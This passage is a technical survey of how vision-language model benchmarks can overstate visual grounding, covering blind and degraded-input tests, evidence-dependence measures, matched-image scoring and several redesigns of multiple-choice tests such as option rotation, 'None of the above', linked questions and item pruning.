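In *VideoSEAL*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search long videos. They had a record of each search, so they could check the evidence without asking the agent to report it. They first checked whether the agent had accessed any part of the video that overlapped the annotated evidence, using a threshold of only 0.05 for intersection over union. They then had a language model judge whether the search results supported the answer. The table shows the results on LVBench, whose videos average over an hour. VideoSEAL is the researchers' own system.

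| Agent | Reached the marked evidence, all questions | Reached it, correct answers only | Correct answers that the judge found unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongVT | 8.8% | 11.1% | 70.8% |
| Video-MTR | 17.5% | 16.7% | 62.1% |
| VideoMind | 27.5% | 37.1% | 54.3% |
| VideoAgent | 28.1% | 16.2% | 47.1% |
| Ego-R1 | 41.9% | 49.6% | 37.8% |
| DrVideo | 44.8% | 45.3% | 41.4% |
| VideoSEAL | 52.8% | 59.4% | 11.3% |

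Depending on the agent, 41% to 89% of correct answers came from searches that never reached the marked evidence. If correct answers depended on reaching that evidence, the figures in the second column should be far higher than those in the first. The two are close for most agents, and the second is lower for VideoAgent. Either the agents often answer in some other way, or the annotations miss much of the useful evidence.

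Another experiment suggests that both happen. Qiu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B a 16-second clip from outside the marked evidence and let it decline to answer. It answered 14.6% of the time, and 53.5% of those answers were right, about twice the rate expected from guessing among four options. Some of those clips may have contained the answer, and in other cases the model may have known or guessed it. With a clip from the marked evidence, it answered 73.5% of the time, and 84.0% of those answers were right.

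The pass mark can also produce both false passes and false failures. An agent that opens 200 seconds of video around a ten-second event scores exactly 0.05 and passes, even if it overlooks the event. An agent that opens the ten most useful seconds of a four-minute interval scores 0.04 and fails. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fine-Grained Evidence Disentanglement in VideoQA* (2026) similarly notes that the marked intervals in NExT-GQA are continuous and may include frames that matter little to the answer.

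The judge has a different weakness. It reads the record of the search, so it can check whether the answer follows from a clip's description but not whether the description is true. VideoSEAL also has an advantage on this test, because it can answer only after a separate model has looked at the clips and found them sufficient.

A model may even locate the right part of an image without seeing it. In *PhysAlign* (2026), a test of physics problems with diagrams, removing the image made only seven of ten models less accurate at locating evidence. The remaining text and other cues were evidently enough to find some of the locations.

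### Seeing the object but writing the wrong coordinates

A model may see an object clearly and still report its position badly. *PointerBench* (2026), which tests pointing at small targets on a computer screen, reports average scores of 77.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Gemini scores are based on raw outputs, with no conversion between coordinate systems. If a model gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and the grader reads them as pixels, a correct "500" for the middle of a screen 1,920 pixels wide will land about a quarter of the way across. Scores near zero are more likely to come from such a mismatch than from an inability to see the targets.

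*GroundAnything* (2026) therefore warns that a model that fails its pointing format may still be able to point. Good scores are easier to interpret. The same paper reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 93.17% on ScreenSpot-Pro, another screen test, so having to write coordinates doesn't generally hold strong models back.

Written coordinates can even be more precise than boxes predicted directly by a small added network, called a head. In *LOCUS* (2026), the written boxes of Qwen3-VL-2B beat those of every such head at the strict pass mark of 0.9, although the model had no extra training for the task.

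Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, provide evidence that some location errors arise before the model writes anything. Each layer of a language model runs several attention computations side by side, which are also called heads. Park and colleagues looked for the ones that draw information from the right part of the picture:

1. Ask the model to draw a box around a described object.
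2. For each attention head, add up the attention that each output token gives to the visual tokens inside the correct box.
3. Average the totals over the output tokens and over 200 examples.
4. Switch off the 20 highest-scoring heads and measure accuracy again.

Those 20 heads make up about 2% of the total. Across eleven models and five location benchmarks, switching them off lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while switching off 20 random heads had little effect. The models still wrote box coordinates in the required form, but the boxes were in the wrong places, so losing these heads damages the ability to find the object.

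The same heads also matter for questions about attributes, counts and spatial relations, so a location test measures something models also use to answer ordinary visual questions. But the heads are part of the language model, and those found in one vision-language model also mattered in others with the same language model and a different vision encoder. A location score can therefore fall because the language model is damaged, just as part of the RefCOCO collapse under pruning came from wrong position numbers.

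Some tests control when the model receives the evidence instead of using coordinates. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) gives models information about a scene in layers over several turns, and counts an answer as ungrounded if the model gave it before receiving the layer that supports it. Gemini-3.7-Flash was right 83.0% of the time, but only 58.8% when ungrounded answers didn't count. An early guess doesn't show that the model would have ignored the evidence once it arrived.

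### Changing the evidence

The simplest change is to remove the whole video, as in any blind test. In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) tested twenty models on 600 multiple-choice questions from Video-MME, once with the video and once with a black screen. The difference in accuracy, which Lee calls the visual dependency gap, shows how much the video helps overall.

| Model | With video | Black screen | Gap |
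|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.0% | 33.3% | 29.7 |
| InternVL2-2B | 51.3% | 29.5% | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.4% | 40.7% | 10.7 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B | 44.0% | 41.5% | 2.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B, stored in 4 bits | 45.2% | 45.2% | 0.0 |

InternVL2-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B are almost equally accurate, but InternVL2-2B gains twice as much from the video. This is the best evidence in the study that accuracy can hide a difference in how models use vision. Such pairs are not typical, though, because more accurate models usually gain more from the video. Lee describes accuracy and this gain as weakly correlated, but the correlation across the twenty models in the paper's own results is about 0.9.

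The 4-bit model seems to have got no information from the video. Lee didn't test it at full precision, so we can't tell whether compression caused the problem or changed the model's score.

Lee also compressed the video files themselves. At the strongest setting, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 60.2%, partly because some answers went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right. In a follow-up analysis that pooled three models, compression changed whether the answer was correct on 18 of 544 questions. For 11 of those 18, the video had turned a wrong answer into a right one, compared with 87 of the other 526. Compression thus mostly affected questions that depended on the video, but 18 questions is a small sample.

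The gap doesn't show which part of the video mattered. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, use a more specific test for models that have to give the start and end of a described event. They edit the frames that show the event and, as a placebo, the same number of frames elsewhere in the video. They then compute

evidence dependence = (fall in the correct answer's likelihood when the event changes) − (fall when other frames change)

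The placebo matters because any edit may disturb a model. If both edits lower the likelihood equally, the answer doesn't depend on the event in particular.

Further training had raised the accuracy of four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 9 to 20 points, but by this measure their answers depended on the event no more than the original model's did. Jin and colleagues attribute part of the gain to blind guessing and to learning how one set of annotators marks intervals. A model can therefore get better at naming where the evidence is without relying on it more.

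Training on right answers doesn't always have this result. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) reports that such training raised a small model's accuracy on one type of question from 0.70 to at least 0.94. The gap between sighted and blind performance also grew, from 0.28 to at least 0.47, so most of the improvement depended on the video.

A model that names a location before answering may not use it. *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* (2026) swapped the video interval a model had named for the correct one. This raised accuracy by only 1.6 points for Video-Thinker and 3.4 for Video-o3, and swapping in a random interval also made little difference.

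An unchanged answer can also mean that enough evidence remained after the edit. In *Beneath the Scores* (2026), dropping or replacing half of the frames in the correct part of a long video changed accuracy by at most about 5 points, because neighbouring frames often show similar content. If the answer does change, that shows only that the edited region influenced it.

*Beyond Accuracy*, by Zafar, Murali and Vashist, tested medical models on four benchmarks with real, blank and shuffled images. Training that rewarded right answers raised accuracy but weakened the link between the answers and the images, according to Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*. The higher accuracy could be masking a loss of vision, but a model can also rely less on an image without having become worse at seeing it.

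### Matched images and all-or-nothing scores

*NaturalBench* (2024) pairs two similar photographs with two questions, and each question has a different answer for each photograph. A model gets the group point only if it answers all four combinations of photograph and question correctly. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and one that guesses randomly scores 6.3%, or (1/2)⁴.

In the original comparison, GPT-4o answered 81.6% of the individual questions correctly but only 39.6% of the groups, while people got 92.1% of the groups right. A later revision added Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 47.3%, and OpenAI's o3, at 55.1%. Both date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published scores for the strongest models of late 2026. Researchers still use the benchmark on newer open models, as in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026).

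The group scores are low mostly because a model must get all four answers right. o3 answered 86.1% of the individual questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right 55.0% of the time (0.861⁴), which is almost exactly its group score. The older LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 14.8%, well below the 22.5% that the same calculation predicts, which suggests that it often repeated an answer across the two photographs.

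A failed group doesn't prove that the model couldn't tell the photographs apart. When the researchers adjusted the threshold between the two answers so that GPT-4o had to give each answer exactly twice per group, its group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The adjustment makes the task easier, since a random guess now succeeds one time in six, but this explains only a small part of the rise. GPT-4o could often tell which photograph fitted an answer better but still gave the same answer for both.

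*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to current models. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions, most of them with images. All are easy for people, but at least one model had failed each of them during development. The main score is the probability that a model answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 right answers.

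| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16 tries, vision families | All 16 tries, maths and symbol families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% | 75.2% |

The best five models scored 96 to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict score. If their errors had been random, they would have given 16 right answers in a row only about 60% of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions a model always got wrong and half to questions it got right only sometimes.

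The strict score magnifies small differences. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all 16. But the score magnifies every kind of failure, including refusals to answer, which account for 4.4 points of Opus's shortfall. No one held people to the same standard, either. They got 90.8% of the questions right on one attempt, and at that rate a person would get all four questions in a family right about 68% of the time.

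An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models to visual perception, most often to misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second judge agreed on 84% of the cases. Since 58% of the questions include an image, errors are only moderately concentrated in vision. Longer reasoning also helped vision least. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on maths and symbols but by only 3.1 on vision.

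### Strong models on questions that need the picture

The best models are much further from human performance when they have to infer something a picture implies but doesn't show. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 open-ended questions about images and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a man stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly, compared with 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 46.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 44.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

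Language priors explain little of these scores. Without the pictures, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, about an eighth of its score with them. It passed only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three blind attempts, and most of its blind successes were on questions with two possible answers. Asadi and colleagues found that earlier models kept 70 to 80% of their scores on older benchmarks when the images were removed.

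The low blind score shows that answering the questions requires the picture, but not how much of its detail. Guo and colleagues attribute 53% of the models' failures to perception, such as missing a decisive cue or misjudging a size, and 41% to inferring what the picture leaves out. But Guo and colleagues rejected any question that an enlarged crop of the picture would make obvious. This excludes most tests of fine detail, so a model could become worse at reading small print and still get much the same score.

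## Can multiple-choice tests be made to register the loss?

Several changes to a multiple-choice test make the score fall further when a model loses vision, but most of them only counter random guessing. A change can expose a hidden loss only if it makes the model guess wrong more often on items it can no longer see, or adds more items that require the lost detail.

### The case for multiple choice

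A script can compare a letter with an answer key exactly, at almost no cost, and nobody has to choose a judge. The options also clarify the question by showing how much detail the examiner wants. Without them, someone asked what is in a picture could say "an animal", "a dog" or "a poodle".

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, found that open-ended questions, an alternative to multiple choice, can be graded very inaccurately. They gave 12 models questions of this kind from VQAv2, the dataset of paired pictures, and graded the replies with its official word-matching script. GPT-4o scored 32%, which rose to 88% when people corrected the script's mistakes. The researchers then built a language-model judge that agreed closely with people. The script's scores for the 12 models had a rank correlation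 of only 0.09 with the judge's, so the script was almost useless for ranking the models.

A different problem with judges is that scores can depend on which version of the judge is used. When two versions of GPT-4o graded the same replies to another benchmark, they ranked the 12 models identically, but one version's scores were 6% higher because it tended to give full marks to nearly correct answers. A lab that used the stricter version before compressing a model and the more lenient one afterwards could miss a loss of that size. It can avoid this by saving the replies and grading both sets with the same judge, so the problem matters most when comparing scores published at different times.

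### Harder distractors

Zhang and colleagues' answer is AutoConverter, a system that turns open-ended questions into four-option ones. GPT-4o plays all the roles:

1. Five proposers write wrong answers, each based on one type of error, such as misreading the picture, misunderstanding a concept or reasoning badly.
2. A reviewer criticizes the wrong answers, and the proposers revise them.
3. A selector picks the three hardest.
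4. A checker rates from 1 to 5 how clearly the question has a single right answer. If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors, up to three times.

On MMMU, four models averaged 41.8% with the original human-written distractors, 46.0% with distractors GPT-4o wrote from one simple prompt, and 40.7% with AutoConverter's. Removing the refiner lowered accuracy to 37.8%, but it also lowered the checker's average rating from 4.69 to 4.28, so some of the added difficulty probably came from questions with more than one defensible answer.

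The researchers used AutoConverter to build VMCBench, which has 9,018 questions from 20 datasets. Annotators checked 1,101 of the 8,151 questions with the top rating and found that 5% were wrong, so about 350 faulty questions probably remain among the rest. These matter little for measuring a loss, because the same faults affect the scores before and after.

Wrong options based on misreadings could make a score much more sensitive to lost vision. One question shows a food web and asks which species suffers directly if all the rabbits die. The wrong options include the snake, which a reader would choose after following the wrong arrow, and the deer, which is visually close to the rabbit. A model that could no longer trace the arrows might choose these more often than chance, so its score would fall further than if it guessed at random.

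Zhang and colleagues, however, selected distractors for difficulty rather than for this purpose. They measured difficulty by accuracy with the pictures, which also falls when a question demands more knowledge. GPT-4o wrote the wrong options but not the right ones, so a model trained on such questions might learn to recognize GPT-4o's style, much as a small model did with the driving questions of Kulgod and colleagues.

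### Changing the list of options

Other fixes keep the question the same and change the answer options or the scoring rule. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which a model can no longer see 20 of every 100 items. It shows how many points the score falls if the model guesses at random on those items, and if a coarse cue lets it guess 90% of them correctly.

| Version of the test | Random guesses | Guesses from a coarse cue |
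|---|---|---|
| Four options | 15 | 2 |
| Ten options | 18 | 2, if the new options are as easy to rule out |
| Four options, right in every rotation | 20 | 2, if the model always makes the same choice |
| "None of the above" replaces one of four options | 15 | 6.5, if the model never chooses it when guessing |

The third row covers rotating the answer options. *MMBench* (2023) introduced a version called CircularEval, which asks a four-option question four times, moving every option along one place each time. The model gets the point only if it answers correctly all four times. A model that always answers "A" scores zero instead of about 25%, and one that guesses at random succeeds once in 256 attempts. By Rosenthal and colleagues' count, this turns the 1,292 questions in the benchmark's development set into 4,876 prompts, although the grader can stop at the first wrong answer.

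Rotating the answer options often lowers scores substantially. *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation* (2024) reports relative drops of 16.9 to 30.4%. In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-5-nano fell from 71.0% to 48.0% on one benchmark but only from 72.3% to 66.8% on another, so similar ordinary scores can include very different amounts of luck. The ranking of models stayed broadly the same, and the paper concludes that ordinary scoring is enough for comparing models, though that doesn't make it enough for detecting a loss in one model. Rotation can't detect a well-masked loss either, because a model that recognizes a beach will choose the beach answer wherever it appears in the list.

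Adding options has a similar limit. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) filters out text-answerable questions and raises the number of options from four to ten, which reduces the success rate of random guesses from 25% to 10%. The high blind scores that Asadi and colleagues found on MMMU-Pro come from a four-option version, so they don't measure the effect of the extra options.

MMMU-Pro also has a setting in which the question and options appear only inside the picture. A model that can no longer read small print will then fail even on questions whose answers it knows. The score registers that loss but doesn't show whether the model could still see the rest of the picture.

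### None of the above

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, replaced one randomly chosen option in each question with "None of the above". In a four-option question, this removes the right answer a quarter of the time, making "None of the above" correct. A model that picks the most plausible option will then be wrong. They left a question unchanged if removing the best answer would make a second-best one acceptable, as in about 20% of the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

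Across six text-only benchmarks, 18 language models lost an average of 12 points. On the three benchmarks where Elhady and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning, it reduced the average drop only from 5.6 points to 5.2. The results show that models have trouble recognizing when the right answer is missing, but because none of the questions had pictures, they don't show that the method detects lost vision. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) applies the idea to video by deleting the right answers from Video-MME questions. It tests whether models recognize that the answer is missing when "None of the above" is an option, when the instructions merely allow them to reply "none", and when they get no hint.

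A stricter version, the MM-UPD benchmark used in *Dr. No* (2026), pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable one. In one part of the benchmark, the unsolvable question leaves the right answer out of its options. In the others, the options don't fit the question or the question doesn't fit the picture. The model earns the point only if it answers the solvable question correctly and declines to answer the unsolvable one. A model that always picks the option that best fits a blurry scene fails every pair because it never declines.

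A model that can get the answer from the text can still pass without the picture, since it will detect that the answer is missing. A low score also doesn't prove poor vision. Lan and colleagues found that most models rarely chose "unknown" even when most of the picture was black, so a model may fail the pairs simply because it always answers.

### Linked questions

Linked questions test whether a model can do the steps an answer requires. *MMEVALPRO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,138 questions from MMMU, ScienceQA and the visual mathematics benchmark MathVista. For each one, annotators wrote a perception question about the picture and a knowledge question about the reasoning. For example, if the original question asks for an angle in a diagram, the perception question asks how many triangles the diagram contains. The main score, Genuine Accuracy, gives credit only when the model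 answers all three questions correctly.

| | Original questions | All three right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without images | 53.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o with images | 64.7% | 30.1% |
| Random guessing | 31.3% | 2.5% |
| Graduate students | 72.7% | 62.9% |

Removing the images lowers GPT-4o's score by 12 points on the original questions and 22 on the linked ones. After correction for chance, it keeps 65% of its accuracy without images on the original questions but only 20% on the linked ones. This is good evidence that the linked score responds to a total loss of sight. A partial loss is harder to detect, because the perception question has to depend on the same detail as the original question. A model could lose the ability to read an angle label and still count triangles, so a perception question about the number of triangles would miss the loss.

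The separate scores may not show which kind of ability a model has lost. A drop in perception accuracy alone would suggest lost vision, but worse vision would probably lower knowledge accuracy too, because the knowledge questions also depend on the pictures. Images raised GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 25 points on the perception questions and 19 on the knowledge questions. One of the sample knowledge questions asks for the sum of two angles marked in a diagram.

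### Diagnosing individual items

Designers can also look for questions that already require the picture. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SRCoD, which sorts multiple-choice items by the evidence they need. It runs 14 models on each item with the picture and question, the picture alone, the question alone, and neither, and the models always see the answer options. A statistical model then combines their results with a separate estimate of how much the picture and the text each reveal about the answer. This estimate makes the sorting less dependent on which models were tested.

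SRCoD puts each item in one of four groups:

- **Textual-dominant:** the question and options are enough. Asked the colour of a sidewalk, most people would say gray.
- **Visual-dominant:** the picture and options are enough. If every option is a type of shoe, a viewer can find the man's black leather boots without reading the question.
- **Redundant:** either is enough. Asked which object has a green blanket on its back, a reader can choose "horse" over "bicycle", "car" and "building". A viewer who can't see the question will choose it too, because horses dominate the picture.
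- **Synergistic:** only the combination is enough, as when the question asks for the colour of the chair next to the blue couch.

To check these labels, people answered 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks with either the picture or the question hidden. SRCoD agreed with the resulting human labels on 61% of items, compared with 56% for the best earlier method and 25% for random labelling. That is accurate enough to help estimate how many items of each type a benchmark contains, but not to decide which individual questions to delete. Weak models in the pool can also distort the labels. If they can't read molecular diagrams, for instance, the method may overestimate how much an item depends on combining picture and text.

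The groups also don't indicate how much of the picture an item needs. Zhang and colleagues regard synergistic items as the strongest evidence of multimodal understanding, but a model with blurred vision could probably still answer one that asks for the colour of a large chair. The boots question, which needs more local detail, is outside that group. Keeping only synergistic items could therefore make the test less sensitive to lost detail.

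### Pruning the predictable items

Brown and colleagues remove items that a model can answer from the text. Their Iterative Bias Pruning uses the bias scores from the Test-set Stress-Test, which are high for predictable answers:

1. Compute a bias score for every remaining item.
2. Stop if the highest score is below a chosen threshold.
3. Otherwise, remove a small batch of items, chosen mainly for their high scores.
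4. Repeat until the scores are low enough or the removals reach a set limit.

The scores have to be recomputed because each removal changes the statistics of the remaining questions. If most counting questions have the answer "2", removing many of those with that answer may make "3" the best guess.

On VSI-Bench, where at least half of the questions ask for a number instead of offering options, the procedure removed 937 of 3,056 items, including 37% of the counting questions and 26% of those about the order in which objects appear. Among the size questions, it targeted those about objects whose size hardly varies. Dishwashers in the dataset measure about 90 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3, so a model can estimate their size without looking. It does have to look at ceiling lights, which average 72 centimetres with a standard deviation of 56.

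Brown and colleagues then retested their video model, before and after its training on 10,000 similar questions.

| Model and benchmark | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, original | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 |
| Untrained, pruned | 31.3% | 20.3% | 11.0 |
| Trained, original | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 |
| Trained, pruned | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.6 |

Pruning lowered the untrained model's scores with and without video by about the same amount, so the gap between them barely changed. For the trained model, which had learned the shortcuts, the gap grew by a third. Without the video, that model would lose 22% of its score on the original benchmark and 34% on the pruned one. Pruning therefore helps most when developers have trained the model on similar data. The experiment removes the whole video, so it doesn't show how much a partial loss would lower scores on the pruned benchmark.

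### Lucky guesses in B-Clean

B-Clean, from Asadi and colleagues, is simpler and much more drastic. It runs all the models being compared without the images, deletes every item that at least one of them answers correctly, and then tests them with images on the remaining items. An optional extra step also deletes items that a trained text-only model can answer. B-Clean removed 74 to 77% of the items in each of three benchmarks when it was used without that step to compare GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro.

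Much of this deletion may be luck. A model guessing at random among four options gets a question wrong three times in four, so three independent guessers all get it wrong with probability (3/4)³. They would therefore delete

1 − (3/4)³ ≈ 58%

of the items without knowing anything. With five options, the figure is 1 − (4/5)³ ≈ 49%. The versions that Asadi and colleagues used had four options for MMMU-Pro and up to five for the other two. On the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, three guessers would delete only 27%.

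The real models did better than chance without the images, so some deletions were deserved. Suppose that at least one model can truly answer a share k of the items from the text, and that all three guess independently on the rest. If guessing alone would delete a share r, then

share deleted = k + (1 − k)r

Solving for k gives a rough estimate of how many deletions were luck.

| Benchmark | Deleted by B-Clean | Deleted if all three only guess | Estimated share of deletions due to luck |
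|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 75% | 58% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, five options | 74% | 49% | 33% |
| MicroVQA, up to five options | 77% | 49% | 29% |

The estimates would be lower if the models tended to make the same guesses. For MicroVQA, the share could be slightly higher because some of its questions have fewer than five options. Comparing more models makes the problem worse, since ten models guessing at random would eliminate 94% of the questions in a four-option benchmark.

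The original *MMMU-Pro* filter reduced this luck by running each text-only model ten times and counting a question as answerable only if the model was right more than five times. A random guesser passes that test on about 2% of four-option questions, compared with 25% on a single try. Repetition doesn't help if a model makes the same lucky guess every time, but shuffling the options between tries would catch guesses based on position.

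Asadi and colleagues report that cleaning changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks, which they see as a sign that answers from text had inflated the original scores. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places. They are now 1.1 points apart on the cleaned MMMU-Pro, or about five questions out of 428, and 2.0 points apart on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM, or about ten out of 514. These differences are too small to show which model is better. The narrowing on MMMU-Pro is more substantial, because GPT-5.1 led by 8 points before cleaning.

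On MicroVQA, the models scored 61.5 to 68.8% with images before cleaning and 15.4 to 23.2% afterwards, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The low scores don't show that the models can't use microscope images, because B-Clean keeps only the questions that every model got wrong without the image. Many of those questions have misleading text, and a model that repeats its blind answers scores zero on them. With scores already this close to chance, the cleaned test can barely detect a loss of vision.

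Asadi and colleagues present B-Clean as a way to compare a particular set of models, and they warn against treating its scores as absolute measures. The same caution applies when comparing a model before and after compression. If researchers clean the benchmark using only the original model, the compressed one may still guess the answers to some of the remaining questions from the text alone.

### Items that need only a glimpse

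Removing questions that models can answer without the image also leaves in those that need only a coarse visual cue, such as which sport a photograph shows, and could even raise their proportion.

A better filter for detecting lost vision would delete items that models still answer correctly when the picture is badly blurred or shrunk. VTC-Bench's filter is close to this, but to limit the effect of luck, designers would also need to run each item several times and use different models to choose the items than the ones they finally test.

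They could then check the result directly by degrading the pictures in steps and seeing whether the score falls at each step. Blurring would test sensitivity to lost detail but not to every kind of damage. Corrupted position numbers, for example, would lower the score only if some questions depended on exact positions.
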